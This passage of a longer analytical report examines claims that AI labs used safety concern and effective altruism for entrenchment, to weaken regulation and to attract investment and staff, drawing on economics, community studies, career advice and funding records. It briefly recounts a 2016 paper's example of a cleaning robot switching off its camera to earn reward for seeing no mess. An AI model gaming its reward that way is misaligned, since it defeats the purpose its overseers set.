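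In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his idea "perhaps novel but crude". The theory doesn't measure how much either group contributed, and if the Baptists would have won alone, the bootleggers' support made no difference. It fits the opponents of regulation just as well, because an investor who wants no AI law can use programmers who sincerely love open software as cover. It explains only rules that both groups support, so it doesn't apply to a bill that safety advocates want and the labs fight.

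### What a fixed cost does to a small rival

Economists call the mechanism behind the entrenchment claim "raising rivals' costs", after Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant company can try to ruin its competitors by selling below cost, but it loses money doing so and may never earn it back. Making its competitors' work more expensive is safer. This pays even if the competitors survive, because they produce less and charge more. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard could shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

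They add that for this to succeed, the price the company can charge for its existing output must rise by more than its average cost. Suppose a rule adds one cent to a large lab's cost of answering a query and five cents to its rivals' cost. If the rivals' higher prices let the lab charge three cents more, it gains two cents on every query. If customers would rather give up the product than pay more, the price barely rises and the rule costs the lab money.

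Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (2016) that compliance costs such as audits and legal advice are often fixed, whereas earlier theory concentrated on costs that grow with output. Their paper analyses fixed costs. According to its abstract, a well-placed company in many kinds of market dominated by a few firms can profit from higher fixed costs even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more.

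An example with invented numbers shows why. A large lab has revenue of $10 billion a year. Ten start-ups each have revenue of $20 million and make a profit of $4 million. A new safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. The lab pays 0.05 per cent of its revenue. Each start-up would have to pay 25 per cent, which turns its profit into a loss of $1 million, and all ten close. Their customers had been spending $200 million a year. If half of that spending moves to the lab, and the lab keeps 30 per cent of it as profit, the law changes the lab's yearly profit by

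$100 million × 0.30 − $5 million = +$25 million.

If lawmakers exempt every developer with revenue below $100 million, the start-ups pay nothing and stay open. The lab gains none of their customers and is $5 million worse off, so it should oppose a law that it should want without the exemption.

The exemption protects competition only if it covers the rivals that matter. If the example also includes a mid-sized competitor with revenue of $150 million and a profit of $3 million, that company is too large for the exemption and cannot afford the $5 million cost, so it closes. If half of its sales then go to the lab at the same 30 percent margin, the lab gains $22.5 million, pays its own $5 million, and is $17.5 million better off, even though the ten start-ups are unaffected.

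How lawmakers define "small" also matters. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold based on the characteristics of today's most advanced models will soon cover many more models, including those of firms that may be unable to comply. In the example, the start-ups would be exempt at first but lose the exemption as computing became cheaper.

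An exemption for small firms is also weaker evidence of a lab's motives than of the law's effect. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that lawmakers usually give them extra concessions. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent. A lab that hoped to burden its rivals might therefore have to accept an exemption to get a law passed. The exemption is better evidence of good faith if the lab asked for it before anyone demanded it.

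*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a real law with some of these features. In 2018 California's legislature rushed through a privacy act to head off a stricter measure that voters seemed likely to approve. Lobbyists supplied some of the language, and large companies weakened the law by obtaining softer terms and definitions that favored them. The act also fits the entrenchment theory, because the state's own assessment expected that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, does not accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the act gave consumers new rights.

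Such cases do not show that technology companies regularly seek rules that keep out competitors. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, thinks regulators may come to defer to the companies that understand the technology, even without corruption. Yet he also finds that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His observation is a reason not to assume that a lab wants to block competitors whenever it supports a bill.

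### A harmless reason to ask for rules

A company may also want regulation because it cannot trust its business partners to spend enough on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. In the model, safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount.

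With simple invented values, the model works like this. Let *a* be the safety that the lab adds and *b* the safety that the specialist adds. Revenue is 4 × (*a* + *b*), split equally, so the profits are

lab: 2(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

specialist: 2(*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, because a second would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 2, and each company earns 3. If the law requires the lab to add two units and the finished product to reach four, each company adds two and earns 4, which is 8 in revenue minus 4 in costs. Both earn more and the product is twice as safe, because each can count on the other to do its part.

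A lab that asked for such a law would gain from it without harming a rival. The calculation assumes that customers will pay more for safety, which they may not do when the danger falls on people other than themselves. It also includes only one lab, so it cannot show how the same rules would affect competitors. But it still means that a lab's support for regulation does not by itself prove that the lab is trying to entrench itself.

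Suppose instead that a weak law ignores the lab and requires only that the specialist's finished product reach a safety level of 1.8. The lab can then invest nothing in safety, since the specialist must meet the standard anyway. The lab's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36, and total safety drops from 2 to 1.8. A lab could therefore gain by persuading lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models.

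### How safety work could hold off binding law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, gives the fullest theory of the weakening claim. Both have posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which itself works on AI safety. They borrow their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA. Wu saw the design of these networks as a way to reduce the burden of copyright law on their developers and users. He distinguished two ways to do this with any law. A mechanism of avoidance makes violations harder to detect, or achieves the same result through conduct the law doesn't cover. A mechanism of change alters the law or its penalties, usually through lobbying.

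Yew and Judge find avoidance mainly in privacy technology. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to combine encrypted data so that Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said that the encryption kept each company from seeing personally identifiable information about the other's users. Privacy laws generally apply to personal data, so a company can argue that they do not cover an encrypted exchange, even though the exchange lets it track customers more completely. This example does not involve extinction or effective altruism, but it shows how a measure that really protects people can also help a company avoid regulation.

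Yew and Judge's main addition to Wu is that technology can also be a mechanism of change. Their central example is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The leading labs have published safety frameworks built on "if-then" commitments, in which a lab promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a given capability level. Yew and Judge take their account of these commitments from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and this is the closest their argument comes to effective altruism.

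According to Yew and Judge, the labs describe the science of evaluation as rigorous when they defend their own frameworks, but as "nascent" when governments consider binding rules. In defending their frameworks, Anthropic refers to "strong evidence" of a model's skill and OpenAI to "science-backed" evaluations, which implies that the public can rely on a lab to notice when its model becomes dangerous. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in 2023 when it urged the American government to help develop better tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same idea in a 2024 letter about a California bill, calling the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

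The two descriptions support each other. Because the science is young, governments and companies pay for more research. The research makes the tests more credible, and credible tests make voluntary commitments look sufficient. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for some of this research through an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to rate those bonds highly.

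The labs can reasonably reply that a test may be good enough to guide a company that is free to revise it next month, but still too uncertain to write into a statute that may last for decades. That uncertainty is a reason against fixed technical limits, but a much weaker reason against duties to publish test results, report accidents or admit outside inspectors, which might even help the science mature. If a lab opposes those duties too, or keeps calling the science nascent however much it improves, Yew and Judge's interpretation becomes more plausible.

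Yew and Judge make a similar argument about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some methods use one AI system to supervise another, and they argue that companies' emphasis on this automation hides the workers who still label data and test models, and makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. They also include open models among the mechanisms of change. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act and won an exemption, though not for high-risk uses. In California, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions. Companies on both sides of the dispute over open models can thus present a technical choice as a reason for lighter regulation.

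Yew and Judge argue that these techniques have a second function that the companies' descriptions leave out. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people, or that the descriptions are necessarily false. Their paper shows how safety research could weaken regulation, but it cannot establish whether the research is a pretext or whether a stricter law would have passed without it. Measuring the size of the effect would require other kinds of evidence.

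They acknowledge that Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar argument about "ethical AI" in 2019. After a series of scandals in 2018, technology companies began to promote ethical principles, responsible practices and technical corrections for bias. Ochigame saw this as an attempt to replace strict rules with self-regulation. For example, a police force might adopt "unbiased" facial recognition instead of not using the technology at all. He thought companies liked voluntary practices best, and mandatory adjustments second, provided these did not seriously reduce profits.

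The comparison weakens the argument that effective altruism is especially to blame. In Ochigame's account, the companies used talk of fairness and bias as cover, and critics now say that talk of extinction draws attention away from those same subjects. If labs can use any worthy cause to delay regulation, they might have used another one without effective altruism. A critic who wants to blame the movement in particular has to show that fear of extinction worked better as an excuse than fairness did.

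Yew and Judge fear that safety work will keep binding rules from being adopted, but Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries about what powerful organisations will do with the rules once they exist. He thinks AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. According to Dickinson's summary, this is because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf argues for caution without concluding that safety rules are a mistake. He also sets out the harms that captured rules could do and criticises some of the proposed remedies.

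Empirical work uses "capture" more broadly. For example, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorts corporate influence into 27 patterns. A finding of "capture" therefore supports the claim that a company weakened regulation, or the claim that it entrenched itself, only when the finding specifies what the company obtained.

### Danger as a selling point

The investment claim has no founding text like Stigler's, but ordinary economics suggests two ways it could work. The first is the advertising theory that Alexander rejects, in which a warning of danger implies a powerful product. A warning alone is weak evidence of this, because a start-up with a poor product can issue the same one. Test results are stronger evidence, so a lab that publishes results showing that its model is good at breaking into computers both warns the public and advertises its product.

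The usual objection is that warnings also invite lawsuits and bans. A company that has publicly described a danger will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it, and frightened legislators may ban the product. Whether a warning still raises the company's value depends on how likely investors think such a reaction is. Suppose investors think a lab has a 10 per cent chance of building something worth $500 billion, which makes the lab worth $50 billion today. If a dramatic warning persuades them that the chance is 12 per cent, the lab's value rises to $60 billion. But if they also think the warning creates a one-in-six chance that the government will shut the lab down, its value falls back to $50 billion.

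Few industries sell a product by saying it might kill the customer, so the objection is strong against the idea that fear is obviously profitable advertising. The objection is weaker when investors expect no serious law, because the warning then makes the product seem more impressive at little risk. This connects the claim about investment to the claim about weakening regulation, since a lab that can keep binding rules away has more to gain from talking about danger.

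The second theory, that safety talk could help a company recruit staff, is more plausible. The R Street Institute notes that AI companies must compete for highly specialised people. An engineer who cares about preventing a catastrophe will choose a lab that offers the chance to do so over one that pays the same, and perhaps over one that pays more. A safety mission might also attract effective altruists who have refused to work for ordinary technology companies. Hiring them increases the number of people building advanced AI, whereas hiring an engineer who would otherwise have joined a rival does not.

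A mission also gives employees leverage over the company. People who joined for moral reasons can object, resign or speak to the press when management breaks its promises, and replacing them is expensive. A lab that recruits on its mission is therefore likely to keep some commitments that hurt its business, if only to retain staff. Evidence that a lab made a real sacrifice is compatible with the mild form of the investment claim, in which sincere people run a company that profits from its good name.

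Yew and Judge's discussion of reputation helps separate the mild form from the harsh one. They describe "washing" as promoting a good quality as the essence of a practice that also does harm, and a pretext as a respectable reason that conceals the real one. Scharpf's charge of moral laundering is a charge of washing. Framing is subtler, because a company need only emphasise some facts and leave out others. A recruiter who talks about safety but says little about the race to build stronger models is framing, even if everything the recruiter says is true.

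### What each claim predicts

A sincere company and a cynical one would sometimes behave the same way, since both would publish warnings, pay for safety research and support some regulation. The most informative cases are therefore those in which safety and profit conflict.

| | Investment claim | Weakening claim | Entrenchment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying positions | The lab welcomes concern about AI but resists bans and liability that would frighten investors | The lab praises voluntary commitments and opposes binding duties, including simple ones such as disclosure | The lab supports licences and fixed costs that reach small or open-source rivals, and resists exemptions |
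| Costly choices | The lab keeps promises that staff and customers care about, and drops them when they threaten its growth | Voluntary commitments seldom delay or restrict a product | The lab accepts a cost when its rivals will bear a heavier one |
| Sources of capital | Donors and investors who share the mission provide money that others would not have provided, especially early on | Labs pay for research and institutions that make self-regulation credible | Labs or their shareholders pay for groups that campaign for the burdensome rules |
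| Public attention | Warnings attract investors and recruits, and cluster around share sales and product launches | Talk of extinction reduces the attention that lawmakers and the press give to present harms | Warnings concentrate on the dangers of open models and new competitors |
| What would count against it | Ordinary investors offered the same money on similar terms, and staff would have joined without the mission | Labs back binding rules that cost them money, or concern about present harms holds steady as fear of extinction grows | Labs ask for exemptions for small developers, or support duties that fall only on the largest companies |

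## How the ideas and the people reached the labs: studies of the community

A safety mission could help a lab recruit only if some engineers already cared about safety. Effective altruism and the older circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom persuaded many of them to care, and also supplied arguments that the labs' founders used to explain their companies' purpose.

### The early institutes and the founding texts

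For years after Yudkowsky helped start the Singularity Institute, few academics took it seriously. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most of them thought the people worried about extinction "very fringe". Many prominent safety researchers nonetheless credit Yudkowsky's essays, and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, though the article is largely critical of the community.)

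Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that DeepMind's founders used the institute's 2010 conference, the Singularity Summit, to meet Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably needling Yudkowsky, who wants companies like OpenAI shut down, but Metz's account supports the claim about DeepMind. If Altman's other claims are also right, Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI helped persuade people to build it.

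The Future of Humanity Institute contributed mainly through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman recommended on his blog months before he co-founded OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute brought people worried about AI risk together with leading AI researchers at conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in California two years later. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles that came out of Asilomar, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), and other groups later produced more than a dozen sets of their own.

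Some of this language passed into the labs' founding texts. Bostrom had proposed that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity, and the Asilomar principles include a nearly identical sentence. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Almost any company might write that phrase, so it proves little by itself. OpenAI also made a more unusual promise, which is better evidence, to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first and to help it instead.

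An ordinary business has no reason to help a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that skimp on safety in a race to build the first powerful AI because only the winner is rewarded. The charter's promise to help a rival win makes sense as an answer to that problem. The charter does not mention effective altruism, and the idea belongs to the older circle, so it counts as the movement's influence only on the broad definition that critics prefer.

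Anthropic's seven founders tied safety to growth more directly. They had left OpenAI partly over differences about safety, and they set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, and that the company was not confident this would go well. It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so serious safety researchers need access to them. Because these models are extremely expensive, anyone who accepts this reasoning will regard raising capital as part of the safety work, though investors can benefit from the reasoning without accepting it.

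The ideas also reached the labs through research papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning the philosophers' fears into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper's examples involve a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid doing so, or switch off its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Engineers could work on such problems without holding any view about extinction. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, and a third, John Schulman, was a co-founder of OpenAI.

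### Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gave the fullest academic account of the community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and ask how its members build and maintain it. They qualitatively analysed four activities: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

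The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to spend her career reducing the risks from AI. She then takes a job at a technology company building large language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. The story illustrates the investment claim, since she ends up helping to make the product because of her ethical concerns.

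Transformer reports that even professional alignment researchers must win the trust of existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. The LessWrong post *Now what?* describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" for recruiting, in which someone who brings two similar people into the field believes they have doubled their impact. The post points out that if everybody reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research.

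Members learn from forecasts how urgent the problem is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, worked on a team there that investigated the beliefs behind its grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses the team was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team published long reports on each hypothesis so that outsiders could check the reasoning. But Open Philanthropy paid for both the forecasts and much of the work they made look urgent, so a mistake in the forecasts could spread widely before anyone had a reason to look for it.

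Safety researchers publish many of their papers as preprints or forum posts, which is fast but avoids formal review. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't use the usual academic venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. The study is a pilot, with only ten papers and one coder, but its result would be surprising if independent checking were common.

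Prizes pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried's foundation offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk. A funder that pays for arguments against its own views behaves better than most, but it still chooses the question and judges the answers.

Ahmed and colleagues show convincingly that these activities reinforce one another, but they cannot show how many people the activities sent to the labs, or what those people would have done otherwise. The student in the example is invented, and many computer science graduates who have never heard of effective altruism want the same job. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare students who joined such groups with similar students who had no group to join. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel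 communities in depth, so a reader cannot tell which of these habits are unique to AI safety and which are shared with groups such as open-source programmers, who also have forums and prizes.

The labs may also have influenced the community. Dan Hendrycks has attributed the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, the companies helped define safety research. That would be closer to what Yew and Judge fear than to a movement steering the labs.

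Later critics have built more on the idea of an epistemic community than the original study can support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines it with Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics, and objects that the labs designed their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation. That objection does not depend on the argument about eugenics. Ahmed herself is more critical in conversation than in the study's abstract. The summary of the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents her as arguing that the field sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, and that American hostility to China drives much of that urgency. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the complaint that ties to effective altruism shut out other voices, but notes that safety research has since broadened to include governance and the study of whole systems.

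### How far safety and ethics research have separated

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard the false matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two people who had written one together.

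A study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's percentage but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, the percentages imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between one of each, so 177 out of 213 are within a field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of collaborations would be within a field.

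The gap is wide, but the headline probably exaggerates it. The calculation has no category for people who work on both subjects, yet 51 per cent of the people in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out or to have assigned each of them to one field.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between AI safety and AI ethics research as fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and that figure drops to zero when 100 leading authors are removed. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the two figures were 52.9 per cent and zero. Much of the apparent fragility therefore comes from the network's reliance on a few prolific authors, and would exist even if the two fields had no disagreement.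 A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a different study with a similar title, examined the content of papers rather than their co-authorship. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack the other field, while safety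 papers were more likely to acknowledge it or try to bridge the two.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show intent. A paper on the reliability of a medical classifier may ignore the debate about extinction simply because it is on another subject. The low number of attacks is more informative, since it suggests that the feud is much more heated in public than in the research. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations, which matters little for a count of this kind but is relevant when she recommends cooperation.

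These studies show how the harm alleged in the weakening claim could occur. A government that takes its advice from safety researchers may hear little from people who study discrimination, because the two groups seldom work together. But neither study shows that safety research displaced ethics research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety, so the two were about equally common at these conferences. Neither study recorded who was an effective altruist, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and forum posts, where the movement's influence is probably strongest.

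### Career advice, before and after 2024

80,000 Hours is the clearest link between the movement and the labs' staff, because it told people which jobs to consider. In June 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated". The article praised the skills, connections and prestige such a job would bring, and suggested that these would usually matter more than the work itself for people early in their careers. It called OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "reasonably inclined towards safety".

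80,000 Hours' advice on capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, was hard to follow. It judged that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful, but thought that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It also guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend roles that might do harm. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to this work, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another. In February 2024, a staff member was still defending the listing of non-safety jobs at the labs on its job board.

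OpenAI's conduct changed the advice about working there. In the spring of 2024 several senior safety researchers resigned, and the public learned that the company had used departing employees' equity to stop them criticising it. That July, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for effective altruist organisations to send it recruits. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and it kept those. Critics replied that a company can call almost any job "alignment", and that readers who see a job advertised on a charity's website will assume the charity approves.

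80,000 Hours published the rewritten guide in August. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that the events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs. The recommendation was still "it's complicated", but 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), as rewritten, now says that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies seem likely to speed up the development of dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid jobs in areas such as model-building, marketing, sales, fundraising and operations unless they have great trust in the company, but still recommends safety research, information security and some policy work.

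The new guide also addresses the main excuse for working at a lab, that somebody else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak because the company presumably expected better work from the person it hired than from the runner-up, and because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that it cannot find enough good people. 80,000 Hours also quotes an anonymous adviser who disagreed, noting that about 6,000 authors had papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth, though even a small contribution to something very dangerous can do great harm.

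This lends the investment claim some support, since 80,000 Hours, the movement's own careers service, says that talent was scarce. It does not say how many readers took jobs because of its advice, so the size of the effect is unknown. One commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a forum post about the service's video programme, thinks the greater harm was to universities, because the advice gave the most ethically motivated people "a green light to go for the companies" when they might otherwise have accepted poor academic pay and become independent critics.

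By 2026 the emphasis had moved again. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that their influence "may disappear soon" and urges them to use it. Its examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the report *AI 2027*, and Jade Leung, who left to work for the British government.

### The argument over joining a lab

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's "constitution", which describes how the model should behave. He nevertheless thinks that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In a wiser world, he writes, nobody would allow Anthropic or any other company to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge.

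He joined because he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in the world as it is. A leading lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share evidence of it, set standards for the industry and support regulation. He believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the good they do outweighs the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. He also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful company, so his decision does not depend entirely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm.

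Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument. In a footnote, he admits he is wary of any case that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at serious cost to its business. Yet several of the actions he hopes for, such as supporting a pause, would be very expensive. In another footnote, he warns that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist. Some would be at OpenAI, but others might be at universities, in government or campaigning against all the labs.

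People who oppose joining AI labs argue first that it speeds up AI development. Almost any useful employee helps the company release better models sooner, and competitors respond, so everyone has less time to make the technology safe. Even alignment research can have this effect. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. The method made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces the risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

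Others think outsiders are better placed to restrain the companies, which have every incentive to resist restraint. Carlsmith replies that a pause is valuable mainly because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. Another complaint is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which leaves them prone to the same mistakes and less willing to criticise the company. Carlsmith has less of an answer to this and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

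The hardest objection is that the job may distort a person's judgment. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his work for Anthropic, and promised himself to stay in touch with people who disagree. He also accepted shares, and a reader objected that someone who helps shape Claude should not stand to lose a great deal of money if he concludes that further training is unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that he had never noticed his equity affecting what he argued for inside the company, and another reader replied that people seldom notice their biases. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to keep the shares for the time being, partly because he might give the money away and partly for his and his family's security.

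Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is sincere and unusually candid, which is strong evidence against the idea that the labs' safety staff are pretending. It also illustrates the milder investment claim well. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks Anthropic may help to end the world, but he went to work there because of its attitude to safety, and says he would have been less comfortable at some of its competitors. He worries that his choice will make outsiders trust the company too much. Publishing his doubts reduces that danger among people who read his long essay, but many more will learn only that he joined.

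### Anthropic and the label

Anthropic's leaders have been less forthcoming about the movement than Carlsmith has about the company. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, its president, told Steven Levy of Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the terminology, which she thought a bit "outdated". Critics on the movement's forum found this hard to accept. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. The organisation's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* announced his move to the think tank to work on AI risk, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge.

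Her answer may have been literally true, since people can marry a member of a movement, or share its conclusions, without adopting the label. But it left out facts that readers would have wanted, which makes it a fair example of what Yew and Judge call framing.

There is less evidence about the staff. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who spent several weeks reporting on Anthropic in 2023, wrote that many of its early hires were effective altruists. No published survey gives a percentage, and the company has grown so quickly since then that early hires are a small share of its staff. Carlsmith's impression in 2025 was that he worried substantially more about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. That doesn't fit well with Torres's view of the company as an arm of the movement, but it is consistent with effective altruists having helped to start a company that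 then hired widely.

Anthropic's efforts to distance itself from effective altruism also complicate the accusation that the movement served as cover for investment and lobbying. The company's leaders dropped the name once it had become a liability, but they kept talking about safety, which still appealed to recruits like Carlsmith.

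## Grants, investments and shareholdings: the financial record

Anthropic's first large investments came from effective altruism's richest supporters, though the company's leaders may have dropped the movement's name. The investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's two biggest donors, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and had for years paid for the older circle's work on extinction. Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI.

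The table counts money from these three men and from Open Philanthropy as linked to effective altruism. A stricter count would leave out Tallinn, who belongs more to the older circle, but the results would change very little.

| Lab | Linked share at the start | Linked share later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Tallinn's part of the early rounds, for which there is no reliable figure | Zero since Google bought the company in 2014 |
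| OpenAI | Nothing at the founding in 2015; then $30m ÷ $135m = 22% of the donations to the nonprofit | $30m ÷ $13.1bn = 0.2% once Microsoft's money is included |
| Anthropic | At least $500m ÷ $704m = 71% of the 2021 and 2022 rounds | $704m ÷ $141bn = 0.5% of the money raised before the listing, counting every dollar of the first two rounds |

### DeepMind's first backers

Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was DeepMind's most important early backer. Thiel had given money to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founders through the institute's conference. He was never really an effective altruist, and has since denounced people who want to slow AI down. Other early investors included Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures, Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's fund. Tallinn bought shares and advised the company. He has described such investments as a way to have a voice inside companies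 whose work frightens him.

Any influence he had as a shareholder ended in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. Google has funded the company since then. The older circle's contacts helped DeepMind raise its first capital, but most of that capital came from people investing for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that backers including Musk, Thiel, the investor Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had received only about $135 million, with under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors.

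Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years from March 2017, was large by the standards of the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total that year. One year's share of the grant, about $10 million, would have covered almost a third of that.

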